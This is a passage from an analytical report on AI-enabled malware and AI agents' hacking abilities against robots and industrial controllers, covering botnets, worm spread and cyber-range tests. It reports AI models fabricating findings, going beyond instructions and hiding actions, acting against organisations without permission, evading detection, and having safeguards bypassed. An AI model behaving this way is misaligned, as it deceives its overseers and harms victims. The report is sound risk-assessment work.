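But the variety of machines is the reason most likely to weaken, since AI could make it easier to learn how each one works. The lack of profit and the risk of exposure would still discourage criminals who want a steady income, however capable their tools became.

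### Attackers who want something else

These reasons do not apply to someone like Janit0r, who had no income to protect and wanted the devices to stop working. He appears to have believed he was doing the public a favour. Someone with a grievance against a robot maker, or against robots in general, could reason the same way about a machine that can hurt people.

Governments do not need the income either. Lumen's *KV-botnet* describes a network of home and office devices that hackers in China used to spy on critical infrastructure in the United States, until the FBI took it down in December 2023. *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar case from August, in which the hackers used other people's devices to hide attacks on government agencies. Both groups valued secrecy, so they behaved much like criminals. In a war, a government might value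 causing damage over staying hidden, and VPNFilter's destructive command suggests that at least one government has prepared for that.

Personal grudges are another exception. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the man accused of running Kimwolf harassed the people who exposed him and, according to the criminal complaint, ordered a swatting attack on Synthient's founder. Swatting means making a false emergency call so that armed police rush to someone's home, and it has killed people. If the allegation is true, one of the world's largest botnets belonged to someone willing to put a particular person in physical danger, though he did it through a phone call, which was much easier than finding a dangerous machine in the victim's house.

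The saboteurs who burst water pipes in Denmark wanted damage and publicity, so the prospect of losing income from a botnet would not have deterred them. An extortionist might also have a financial reason to threaten harm if the victim were a manufacturer, which might pay a lot to stop someone from misusing 50,000 of its robots. The owner of a single robot vacuum will not pay much to get it back.

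Botnet operators often sell access to customers, who decide how to use the devices. The operators of the four botnets that authorities disrupted in March sold access to other criminals. iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network* reports that spies and ordinary criminals used the same network of home devices. An operator who only wants money may therefore sell access, perhaps unknowingly, to a customer who wants something worse. Operators have some reason to refuse such customers, since an injury would put their business at risk, but they can rarely tell what a customer intends.

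### The spread threshold

A worm keeps growing only if each infected device infects more than one other device, on average, before someone cleans it or switches it off. Epidemiologists use the same rule for diseases. For a worm that attacks one type of device,

new infections per infected device = vulnerable-type devices met × share still unpatched × chance of success.

"Met" means that the infected device can try to attack the other one, whether by radio, over a local network or across the internet.

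Take a warehouse full of identical robots, with invented numbers. Each robot can reach 20 others, 80% of them lack the latest security fix, and half of all attempts succeed:

20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8.

The first robot infects eight of the 16 unpatched robots around it. Each of the remaining eight then faces attempts from eight infected robots. If the attempts are independent, its chance of escaping them all is one in 256. Two rounds therefore infect practically every unpatched robot in the building, and growth then stops because none are left.

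Now put the same robots in scattered homes, where only one in 20 ever comes within range of another:

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02.

If an attacker infected 1,000 of these robots by some other means, the worm would spread to about 20 more, and those 20 would probably infect none. The worm therefore dies out in the homes, even though the flaw is equally serious in both places.

The warehouse owner can also use the formula to work out how much protection is enough. The owner would have to patch 90% of the robots to bring the figure down to 1 (20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1). Alternatively, the owner could divide up the network so that each robot can reach only two others. The figure would then be 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the outbreak would fade without further patching. The worm would also have to get from one warehouse to the next, perhaps on a technician's laptop, so a fast outbreak at one site might not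 spread nationally.

How malware spreads greatly affects how many devices it can infect. Mirai spread easily among scattered homes because an infected camera could try thousands of addresses around the world in a short time. A worm cannot find most home robots this way because they sit behind a router and connect outward to their maker's servers. But a router may not be enough protection, since Kimwolf's operators found a way to reach devices that owners thought were safe behind one.

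Short-range radio is the most obvious remaining way for malware to spread among robots. Researchers have called some flaws in Unitree's robots wormable over Bluetooth, meaning that malware could use them to spread from one robot to another on its own, but this doesn't establish how far it would spread.

### What happened with phones

Malware has spread by Bluetooth before. Cabir, which appeared in 2004, was the first worm known to spread between mobile phones. It searched for nearby phones running Symbian, then the most common smartphone operating system, and tried to send them a copy of itself. A phone was infected only if its owner accepted the file and agreed to install it. Cabir did little except search for more phones, which drained the battery.

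At the 2005 World Athletics Championships in Helsinki, the phone worm Cabir spread among spectators in the stadium, infecting dozens of phones at most. The crowd put more phones within range of each infected one, but the worm needed each owner's permission, which kept its chance of success low.

*Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* (Wang, González and colleagues, 2009) investigated why no phone virus had yet caused a major outbreak. The researchers used a phone company's anonymised billing records, which showed who called whom and which tower each phone was near, to simulate two kinds of virus. One spread by Bluetooth to phones within 10 metres, and the other sent itself by multimedia message (MMS) to everyone in the phone's address book. Each virus could infect only phones with one operating system, so the researchers varied that system's share of all phones.

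The MMS virus could spread widely only if the operating system it infected had a market share above a sharp threshold of about 9.5%. Below that threshold, the phones that could catch the virus formed small, separate groups, because most of their owners' contacts used other operating systems. Above it, many of these groups joined into one large group, and the virus could spread through that group in hours. The largest operating system ran on only about 3% of all phones at the time, which the researchers thought explained why there had been no major outbreak.

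The Bluetooth virus, by contrast, kept spreading however small the share. At 1%, it needed several months to reach every vulnerable phone, while at 30% it reached 85% of them within hours. This is consistent with the threshold formula because no phone in the simulation was ever patched, cleaned or thrown away, so even a very slow virus eventually reached every vulnerable phone. In reality, owners and manufacturers respond, and a virus that spreads slowly enough dies out.

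Wang and colleagues expected phone viruses to become a serious threat once an operating system passed the threshold. Android passed it long ago, but no worm has spread through phones worldwide. Six years after their prediction, *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) still noted that no real outbreak had occurred. That same year, researchers disclosed Stagefright, a set of flaws that let an attacker take over an Android phone with a multimedia message. They estimated that 950 million phones were vulnerable, but no mass outbreak followed.

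The prediction probably failed because the model included a detailed account of how many vulnerable phones each phone could contact, while the other two factors in the formula were mostly assumed. Meanwhile, phones had become harder to attack, and phone companies could block dangerous messages. A device's popularity makes an outbreak possible but does not guarantee one, so a robot's growing sales are not enough to show that a worm is coming.

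Home robots would also spread a Bluetooth worm less effectively than phones. People took their phones to work, onto trains and into stadiums, and in the simulation this movement eventually brought every vulnerable phone near an infected one. A robot vacuum stays in the house, but delivery robots move around more, and robots at trade fairs, in schools or in rental fleets may be near others of the same model all day. If a worm ever spreads among robots over Bluetooth, it will probably start in settings like these.

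### Attacks that do not need to spread

None of this limits an attacker who takes over a manufacturer's cloud servers. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 robots to scattered homes. With the invented figure of 0.02, a Bluetooth worm that starts in one robot has at most a 2% chance of infecting another. But an attacker who controls the company's servers may be able to command every robot that is online, even if the robots can't reach each other.

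The flaw that exposed other people's Shark vacuums was this kind of central flaw. XCPE used the same arrangement on a far larger scale, although nobody had to break in. Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had built the malware to make money. Videostrong's devices loaded the malware when their owners first switched them on, and the company sold criminals access to them. Videostrong could assemble a botnet of 1.3 million boxes without any box infecting another.

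Patching the robots may not help if the flaw is in the manufacturer's servers. Signed updates may not help either, because an attacker can start a motor with an ordinary command, without installing new firmware.

Central control gives defenders some advantage, because a maker can repair its servers once or switch them off, whereas the authorities could not recall Mirai's code after its author published it. But defenders may have very little time to act. Wang and colleagues found that a slow Bluetooth virus would leave plenty of time to distribute protection, while a command from a maker's servers could reach every connected robot within seconds.

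## What has AI-enabled malware done in real attacks?

In the attacks made public so far, AI-enabled malware has stolen documents, passwords and personal records. None of these attacks involved a robot, a 3D printer or a laboratory instrument. In one case, an AI model directed an intruder towards the industrial systems of a Mexican water utility, but the intruder could not get in.

Most of the evidence comes from security firms and from AI companies that caught people misusing their models. An AI company can see what an attacker asked its model to do, but often not what happened on the victim's network. It cannot see what attackers do when they run a freely available model on their own computers.

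### Malware that calls a model

In November 2025, Google described the first malware it had found that used AI models while running. One program, PROMPTFLUX, was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. But its developer had switched off the function that replaced the old code, and Google saw no sign that PROMPTFLUX could break into a device or network. Google classed it as experimental and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

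PROMPTSTEAL, by contrast, was used in real attacks on targets in Ukraine by APT28, a hacking group within Russia's GRU. The program posed as an image generator. In the background, it requested commands from Qwen, a freely available Chinese model, through an online hosting service, and ran whatever commands it received. These gathered information about the computer and copied the victim's documents, which PROMPTSTEAL then sent to the attackers.

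Any competent programmer could have written those commands into the malware in advance. Requesting them from a model may make the malware harder to recognise, because the commands can differ each time, but the malware then runs commands nobody has checked. A wrong command usually just fails on a laptop, but it could be dangerous on a machine with a motor or a heater, even if the attacker only wanted to gather information.

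Google also found a program called QUIETVAULT in real attacks. It stole software developers' login tokens, then used AI tools already installed on their computers to search for more secrets. Closing the attacker's AI account would not stop malware like this, because the malware does not use one.

PromptLock, which the security firm ESET announced in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service while testing it. It used a model to write code that searched, copied and encrypted a computer's files. Nobody has reported a victim. Counts of AI-enabled malware can include researchers' experiments like this one, which is one reason to give more weight to the few samples that Unit 42 found on customers' machines than to its whole collection.

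In February 2026, Google described HONESTCUE, malware that had Gemini write the code that downloaded and launched a second piece of malware. Google suspected that one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing it. Google had not yet seen any government's hackers gain a breakthrough capability from AI.

By May, Google had examined PROMPTSPY, the Android program that used a model to choose its taps and swipes. PROMPTSPY could also record the PIN or pattern that unlocked the phone, and it blocked attempts to uninstall it. Its operators could remotely replace the key that gave it access to Gemini, so closing an attacker's AI account may stop such malware only until the attacker supplies a new key. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

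### The 2025 espionage campaign

In all these programs, a model supplied one part of the malware. In November 2025, however, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a campaign in which a model carried out most of the attack. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that some of the intrusions succeeded. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, the model's tasks included finding flaws, moving through networks and analysing stolen data.

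The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises Anthropic's estimate in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*: Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently. If a model does a share *a* of the work, the same number of people can attack

1/(1 − *a*)

times as many targets. That is five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%.

This calculation assumes that the percentage measures working hours and that nobody has to check the results. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Suppose an intrusion that used to take people 100 hours now takes them 10. If checking the model's results takes another 10, the gain falls from tenfold to fivefold.

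Some security researchers doubted the whole account and complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let others look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get such good results from models when nobody else could. Anthropic also corrected its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

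Google has since found AI agents in other intrusions, which largely settles the doubt about whether such a campaign was possible. The figure of 80 to 90% is much less certain, because only Anthropic had the records behind it. Even if it is correct, the AI may not have done a large share of the difficult steps.

### What changed in 2026

During 2026, attackers of many kinds began using AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and decided how to profit from it. None of the operations needed an entirely new technique, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

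One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. If they could, the agents rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. PROMPTFLUX was meant to evade detection in much the same way, but this group rewrote its malware before it reached a victim, so the malware did not have to contact a model. Security software on a victim's device would therefore find no communication with an AI service.

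Another group, which included two undergraduates and was probably based in Changsha, China, had AI agents search the firmware of network equipment for flaws and test attacks on its own copies of the products. One project produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Studying firmware is also a large part of the work of attacking a consumer machine, so this is some evidence that AI can reduce the initial work that makes such attacks unattractive. But these flaws were in equipment that guards valuable networks, and finding them does not require an attacker to understand motors or heaters.

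In a third case, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, using AI access stolen from other customers. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, then published a searchable database of people connected with a political movement. AI may matter most to attackers like this one, who have a strong grievance and no team. The activist was also willing to expose strangers to harassment, but the attacks were on websites and databases, which are much more alike than physical machines are.

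Anthropic's figures on ordinary misuse suggest that writing code is still the most common use of AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them (about 560) had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how much of the world's malware AI has written.

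In May, Google reported the first case in which it believed a criminal group had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The group planned to use the attack on a large scale, but Google worked with the software's maker and may have stopped it before it began. The flaw let an intruder skip the second step of a login, but the intruder still needed a working password.

In September, Google described a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google still saw this as an incremental shift rather than a sudden jump to fully autonomous attacks.

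By 16 November, Google had announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes a system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The system examined software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then developed attacks on computers that had not installed the updates. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

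The announcement was stronger than the evidence behind it. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's analysts rated the threat at "Stage 5", meaning AI has carried out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google also sells a defence against such attacks. Its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers still mostly exploit known flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

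Faster attacks on known flaws are a particular problem for consumer machines. A company's IT staff may install an urgent fix within days, but a robot or printer at home can run old firmware for years. If an AI system can use each new fix to develop an attack within hours, publishing the fix puts people who own these machines at greater risk until they install it.

Mancini also describes a July breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as the first case in which OpenAI models went beyond their instructions and hid what they had done. The breach was not a malware attack, but it makes the danger from an AI agent run by a careless operator less hypothetical.

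### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented case involving industrial equipment began as data theft. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, which had recovered a large collection of the attacker's files, asked the industrial security firm Dragos to examine the intrusion at the utility.

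Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and combined 49 modules built on publicly known techniques. Claude revised it whenever something failed. A separate program for controlling compromised computers went from basic to fully working in two days. Dragos concluded that AI had cut development time from days or weeks to hours.

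The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Within hours, Claude found a server running vNode, a gateway that connects industrial equipment to office systems and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for operational technology (OT). Claude still identified the gateway as important to the water system and recommended it as a priority target.

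A single password protected the gateway. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation and ran two rounds of automated password guessing, both of which failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network, and SecurityWeek adds that the attacker gained no view of the utility's industrial operations. Nobody has linked the attacker to a known group.

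### Did AI add anything new?

Dragos concluded that AI made operational technology more visible to intruders already inside an office network, but gave them no new ability to attack industrial equipment. It had not seen AI attack such equipment autonomously. Its conclusion is more credible because Dragos sells protection for industrial networks and could have profited from a more frightening one.

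The evidence that AI makes operational technology (OT) more visible to attackers is good, though it comes from one intrusion. The attacker had come for data and showed no meaningful knowledge of OT, so the model clearly supplied a target that the attacker had not been looking for. A person with the same aim might have passed over an unfamiliar product name in a long list of servers. Dragos did not measure how long a skilled intruder would have taken without AI, so the time saved is an estimate.

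This complicates the idea that AI has little effect on motive. The attacker hadn't set out to interfere with Monterrey's water, but tried the gateway because a model suggested it. The attacker's interest was weak, since they gave up after two failed rounds. But if the password had been easy to guess, someone with no plan and no understanding of water systems might have gained access to the utility's controls.

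The evidence that AI added no new industrial capability is weaker. Claude never got past the login page, and guessing a password is an ordinary attack on an office system, so the intrusion is not evidence of what the model would have done with pumps and valves. Dragos also based its broader judgement on other investigations, but these cover only what attackers have tried. Tests on simulated industrial networks are a better guide to what AI agents can do once inside.

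An attacker may not need a new capability, judging by the burst pipes in Denmark and the warm freezers in France. Finding the equipment is a large part of the work in attacks like these, so AI could be dangerous even if it only made equipment easier to find.

Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, also argued that prevention alone will become less effective and that utilities need such monitoring. It may well be worth buying, but prevention stopped the attack on the gateway in Monterrey, where Claude could not guess the password.

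A model that can identify an industrial gateway and look up its documentation could probably do the same for consumer and laboratory machines. A popular 3D printer should be easy because its manuals are public. An intruder who wanted only files from a university's network could then learn from the model that the network also included a 3D printer or an incubator, without having asked it to look for equipment.

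### The closest cases to consumer machines

The closest any of these attackers came to controlling machines in people's homes was a claim about electric-vehicle chargers. Anthropic reports that extortionists suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the charging current of chargers in customers' homes.

Anthropic reported no case in which the extortionists changed the current, and they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. If their claim was true, they probably had this control through the company's own systems, without infecting any chargers. The immediate danger would have been limited, because a household circuit breaker should cut off an excessive current regardless of the commands sent from the company's servers.

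The Russian espionage group stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also used flaws in streaming services to gain access to live video from people's cameras. Both were spying, and Anthropic did not report that the group took control of a drone.

Google found one group using Gemini to look for flaws in the firmware of TP-Link routers, which are common in homes. Another group, linked to China, used Gemini to develop software that probably manages a network of routers and mobile hotspots to hide the group's traffic.

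The lack of a case involving a robot, printer or laboratory instrument is some evidence that none has happened, but not proof. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel misuse it had found, and a hijacked robot would surely have qualified. But an owner whose printer overheated would probably blame a faulty part, and an attacker who used a freely available model would leave no record with an AI company.

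The attackers' aims probably explain most of the gap. Spies wanted military and diplomatic secrets, criminals wanted data they could sell or use for extortion, and the activist wanted the names of political opponents. They could get all of these from ordinary computers, often within hours, so they had no reason to learn how a printer's heater works.

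## How far do AI agents get in tests?

The best AI agents can now break into a small, fairly well-protected company network without human help, and they have made industrial equipment move in a laboratory. Most tests started the agents from a position that a real attacker would first have to reach, and none measured whether an agent could injure someone.

In Monterrey, a login page stopped Claude before it reached any industrial equipment, so the intrusion didn't show what a model would do once it had access. Researchers can test this by deliberately starting an agent past such a barrier. They often use a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent has to plan an attack and find its own way from one computer to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built the ranges described first below.

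### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a vulnerable route.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress as it approached the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have got further.

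In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three successes to six may be partly luck. The exact rate matters less to an attacker who can try again. At 30% per attempt, and if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

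1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

This works only if nobody reacts to the failures. The range in The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, so nobody could react, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

"Cooling Tower" is closer to this report's subject because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder describes it as a seven-step scenario and reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both initially failed in the office IT systems, before reaching the control system. Those failures provide almost no evidence about whether either model could handle industrial equipment. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

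AISI also estimates how long a task, measured in the time a human expert would need, a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*),

which is 2.8 for eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so the tasks had become too easy to measure the best models.

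### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and this time AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network in three separately administered parts, with signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that automatically blocks attacks on individual computers. The agents began with a network connection but no login. They had to gain administrator control of the Windows computers in the research part without hints from AISI.

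AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

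The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a one in 20 chance of doing as well. Even a 78% success rate would be remarkable, because AISI had expected the network to challenge models for much longer.

The two models' methods may matter more for consumer machines than their success rate. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. An agent that can only run existing tools would struggle to break into a robot or an incubator if nobody has published tools for it.

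AISI misconfigured the router, which made the test easier than intended. The agents could reach internal services directly, without first breaking into other computers, so they were more like intruders already inside the network than outside attackers. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection for login data because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates.

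Other features of the tests may have led AISI to underestimate the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI describes the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. The model could do better with a larger budget, better software around it or a person steering it.

### The missing safeguards

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. These safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit help with an attack. The results therefore show the models' abilities rather than what the public can get them to do. OpenAI told The Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and that it vets people who want fuller access for security work.

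Safeguards may not hold for long against a determined attacker. Earlier in 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. Some attackers avoid company safeguards altogether by running freely available models on their own computers. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper from August 2026, concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into weakly defended company networks without human help. Safeguards on the newest models can keep the strongest tools from most attackers for a while, but they don't affect what attackers can already do with open models.

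### Industrial equipment

Zero Energy put no machinery at risk. Several groups have tested AI against industrial systems, with tasks ranging from planning an attack without carrying it out to keeping a process in a harmful state.

The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them only to plan an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos also counted among the most advanced, succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, less than the best foreign open model at 36.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check why some did better than others. The equipment may also respond differently from what the plan assumes.

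In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported on tests with the kind of industrial controllers that water utilities use. Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies in those tests. This is a smaller achievement than acting alone, but many of the attackers Anthropic caught in 2026 worked in a similar way, with people choosing the targets.

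In October, the American consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They changed their approach when something blocked them.

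These tests are the most direct evidence that an AI agent can get from a computer network to a moving machine. But Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of operational technology (OT) and its own OT laboratories. The tests also could not show where the models would start to fail, because the models met every objective.

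*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows where agents fail. It tested them on four commercial programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors, calculate a response and send commands to pumps or valves. The controllers were real, but each controlled a simulated process that reacted to its commands and sent back sensor readings.

Zhou and colleagues tested five models in 240 runs. In each run, an agent started with a network connection to one of these controllers, a description of the process and a harmful goal, but it did not know which protocol the controller used or which of the stored values mattered. The researchers scored the runs from independent records of the network traffic and the process. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude had reported passwords that did not work, so using independent records was a sensible precaution.

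| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started with a connection to the controller | 240 | |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 | 59% |
| Changed a value that the process depended on | 137 | 96% |
| Kept the process in the intended harmful state | 75 | 55% |

The overall success rate is the product of the three shares, 0.59 × 0.96 × 0.55, or about 31%. The agents had most trouble with the first and last steps. Many never learned to communicate with the controller. Those that did could nearly always change something important, but often failed to make the effect last. A controller's own program can overwrite a value that an attacker has changed, and a brief disturbance may do no damage.

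Feedback seems to have helped agents at the last stage. Among agents that changed a relevant value, 64.0% achieved a lasting effect when they could see more of what the process was doing, compared with 44.2% when they saw less. This could matter for consumer machines, because many already report their temperature, position or camera picture to an app. An attacker who takes over such a machine may also get this feedback.

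At least one run succeeded in each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, so no controller was obscure enough to stop all the agents. A run took about half an hour on average. The test did not include getting into the plant's network, which would have taken the agents extra time.

### A lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner

Only one of these tests involved consumer robots. In March 2026, *Cybersecurity AI* reported 38 flaws that researchers had found with their AI tool: 9 in a Hookii robot lawnmower, 12 in a Hypershell exoskeleton that straps to the body and helps the wearer walk, and 17 in a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The researchers rated 30 of the flaws as high or critical on a standard scoring system.

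Several of the flaws involved movement. The window cleaner obeyed movement commands from a nearby device that had not logged in. The exoskeleton also accepted connections without a login, and its wireless commands included some for the motors. A weakness in the lawnmower maker's servers let the researchers send commands to any of 267 connected mowers, another example of how shared control can let one intrusion reach many machines.

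The evidence for some findings is weaker. Two of the exoskeleton's flaws were identified by reading the app's code, and the researchers had no working test for either. They also suspected, but did not confirm, a programming error that might reverse the effect of a motor setting. A data leak through the window cleaner's cloud service appeared only once. The researchers did not try to hurt anyone or make a robot fall from a window, so they inferred the danger to people from the commands the robots accepted.

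Human operators guided the tool and stepped in for safety when a test reached a manufacturer's servers. The paper's summary claims that finding the flaws would previously have taken months, but the paper estimates that experts would need 33 hours of work, compared with about seven hours with the tool. That makes the tool between four and five times as fast, though the figure is rough because nobody ran a controlled comparison. An outside, human-led team examined the same exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results.

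The researchers develop the tool, and their company sells a defence for robots, so they benefit if readers think AI has made robots much easier to attack. They conclude that anyone with access to such tools could now do this work, but the operators in the study were security professionals. To support the claim, the researchers would have had to test the tool with people who knew nothing about robots. The flaws were also mostly basic, such as missing logins and passwords that nobody had changed. Such flaws are enough for an attacker, but they are better evidence of carelessly made products than of a capable tool.

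The researchers told all three manufacturers about the flaws before publication, when fixes were still pending. Hypershell replied that it was not accepting reports from outside researchers. The researchers chose not to request CVEs because they think the system does little to make products safer, so owners don't have the usual public record of the flaws to check.

The experiments predate both Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models. Newer agents would probably need less guidance, and the seven hours don't establish a limit on what AI can do.

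### Would live defenders stop an agent?

None of AISI's three ranges had a security team watching the network and responding. Some evidence suggests that such a team would have a good chance against an agent. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the NCSC's remark in March that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents could alter malicious code to get past defences on individual computers, but left warning signs when they faced those defences. The agents' results also varied a lot from run to run.

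Both findings predate the Astra models, which beat Zero Energy's automatic protection every time. Paul Shaver of the cybersecurity company Armadin also disputes that agents are noisy. He told Axios in October that they can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. It will remain unclear who is right until someone tests the newest models against a working security team.

A security team that investigates an alarm within an hour could interrupt a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, which takes most of a day, if an alarm goes off early enough. But it would respond far too late to stop an intrusion as fast as Booz Allen's.

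AISI's early ranges had no defenders. This makes them a reasonable model of a house where a printer runs overnight, since homes have no security team, but a poor model of a bank. A university laboratory is somewhere in between, because its IT staff may monitor the network without knowing which connected devices can heat or spin.

### Unfamiliar hardware

Company networks are familiar to AI models because they mostly run Windows and other common software, which people have documented and attacked for decades. A robot or laboratory instrument may run firmware that few people outside the manufacturer have seen. In PLCBench, 41% of runs ended before the agent could read anything from the controller, which suggests that unfamiliar systems are an obstacle.

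AI models are getting better at finding flaws in real products. The security firm Irregular tests them on real software and hardware, where they have to find flaws that nobody planted. Its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of these groups. Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so a product that looks difficult to a human expert is not necessarily difficult for an AI model.

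Mistakes also matter less in a laboratory than in a real attack. Zhou and colleagues reset the controller and the process between runs, so a mistake in one run did not affect the next. In someone's house, a wrong command could crash or disconnect a robot, and the attacker might not get another chance. An attacker could buy the same model of robot to practise on, but the agent would still have to deal with the victim's network and settings.

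Even a failed attack by an agent may disrupt industrial systems, because they can react badly to unexpected traffic. Agents also do not always stay within their instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents being tested have acted against real people and organisations without permission.

### From control to injury

The tests above cover entry, reach and control, but not the other three conditions for harm, which are motive, failed protection and exposure.

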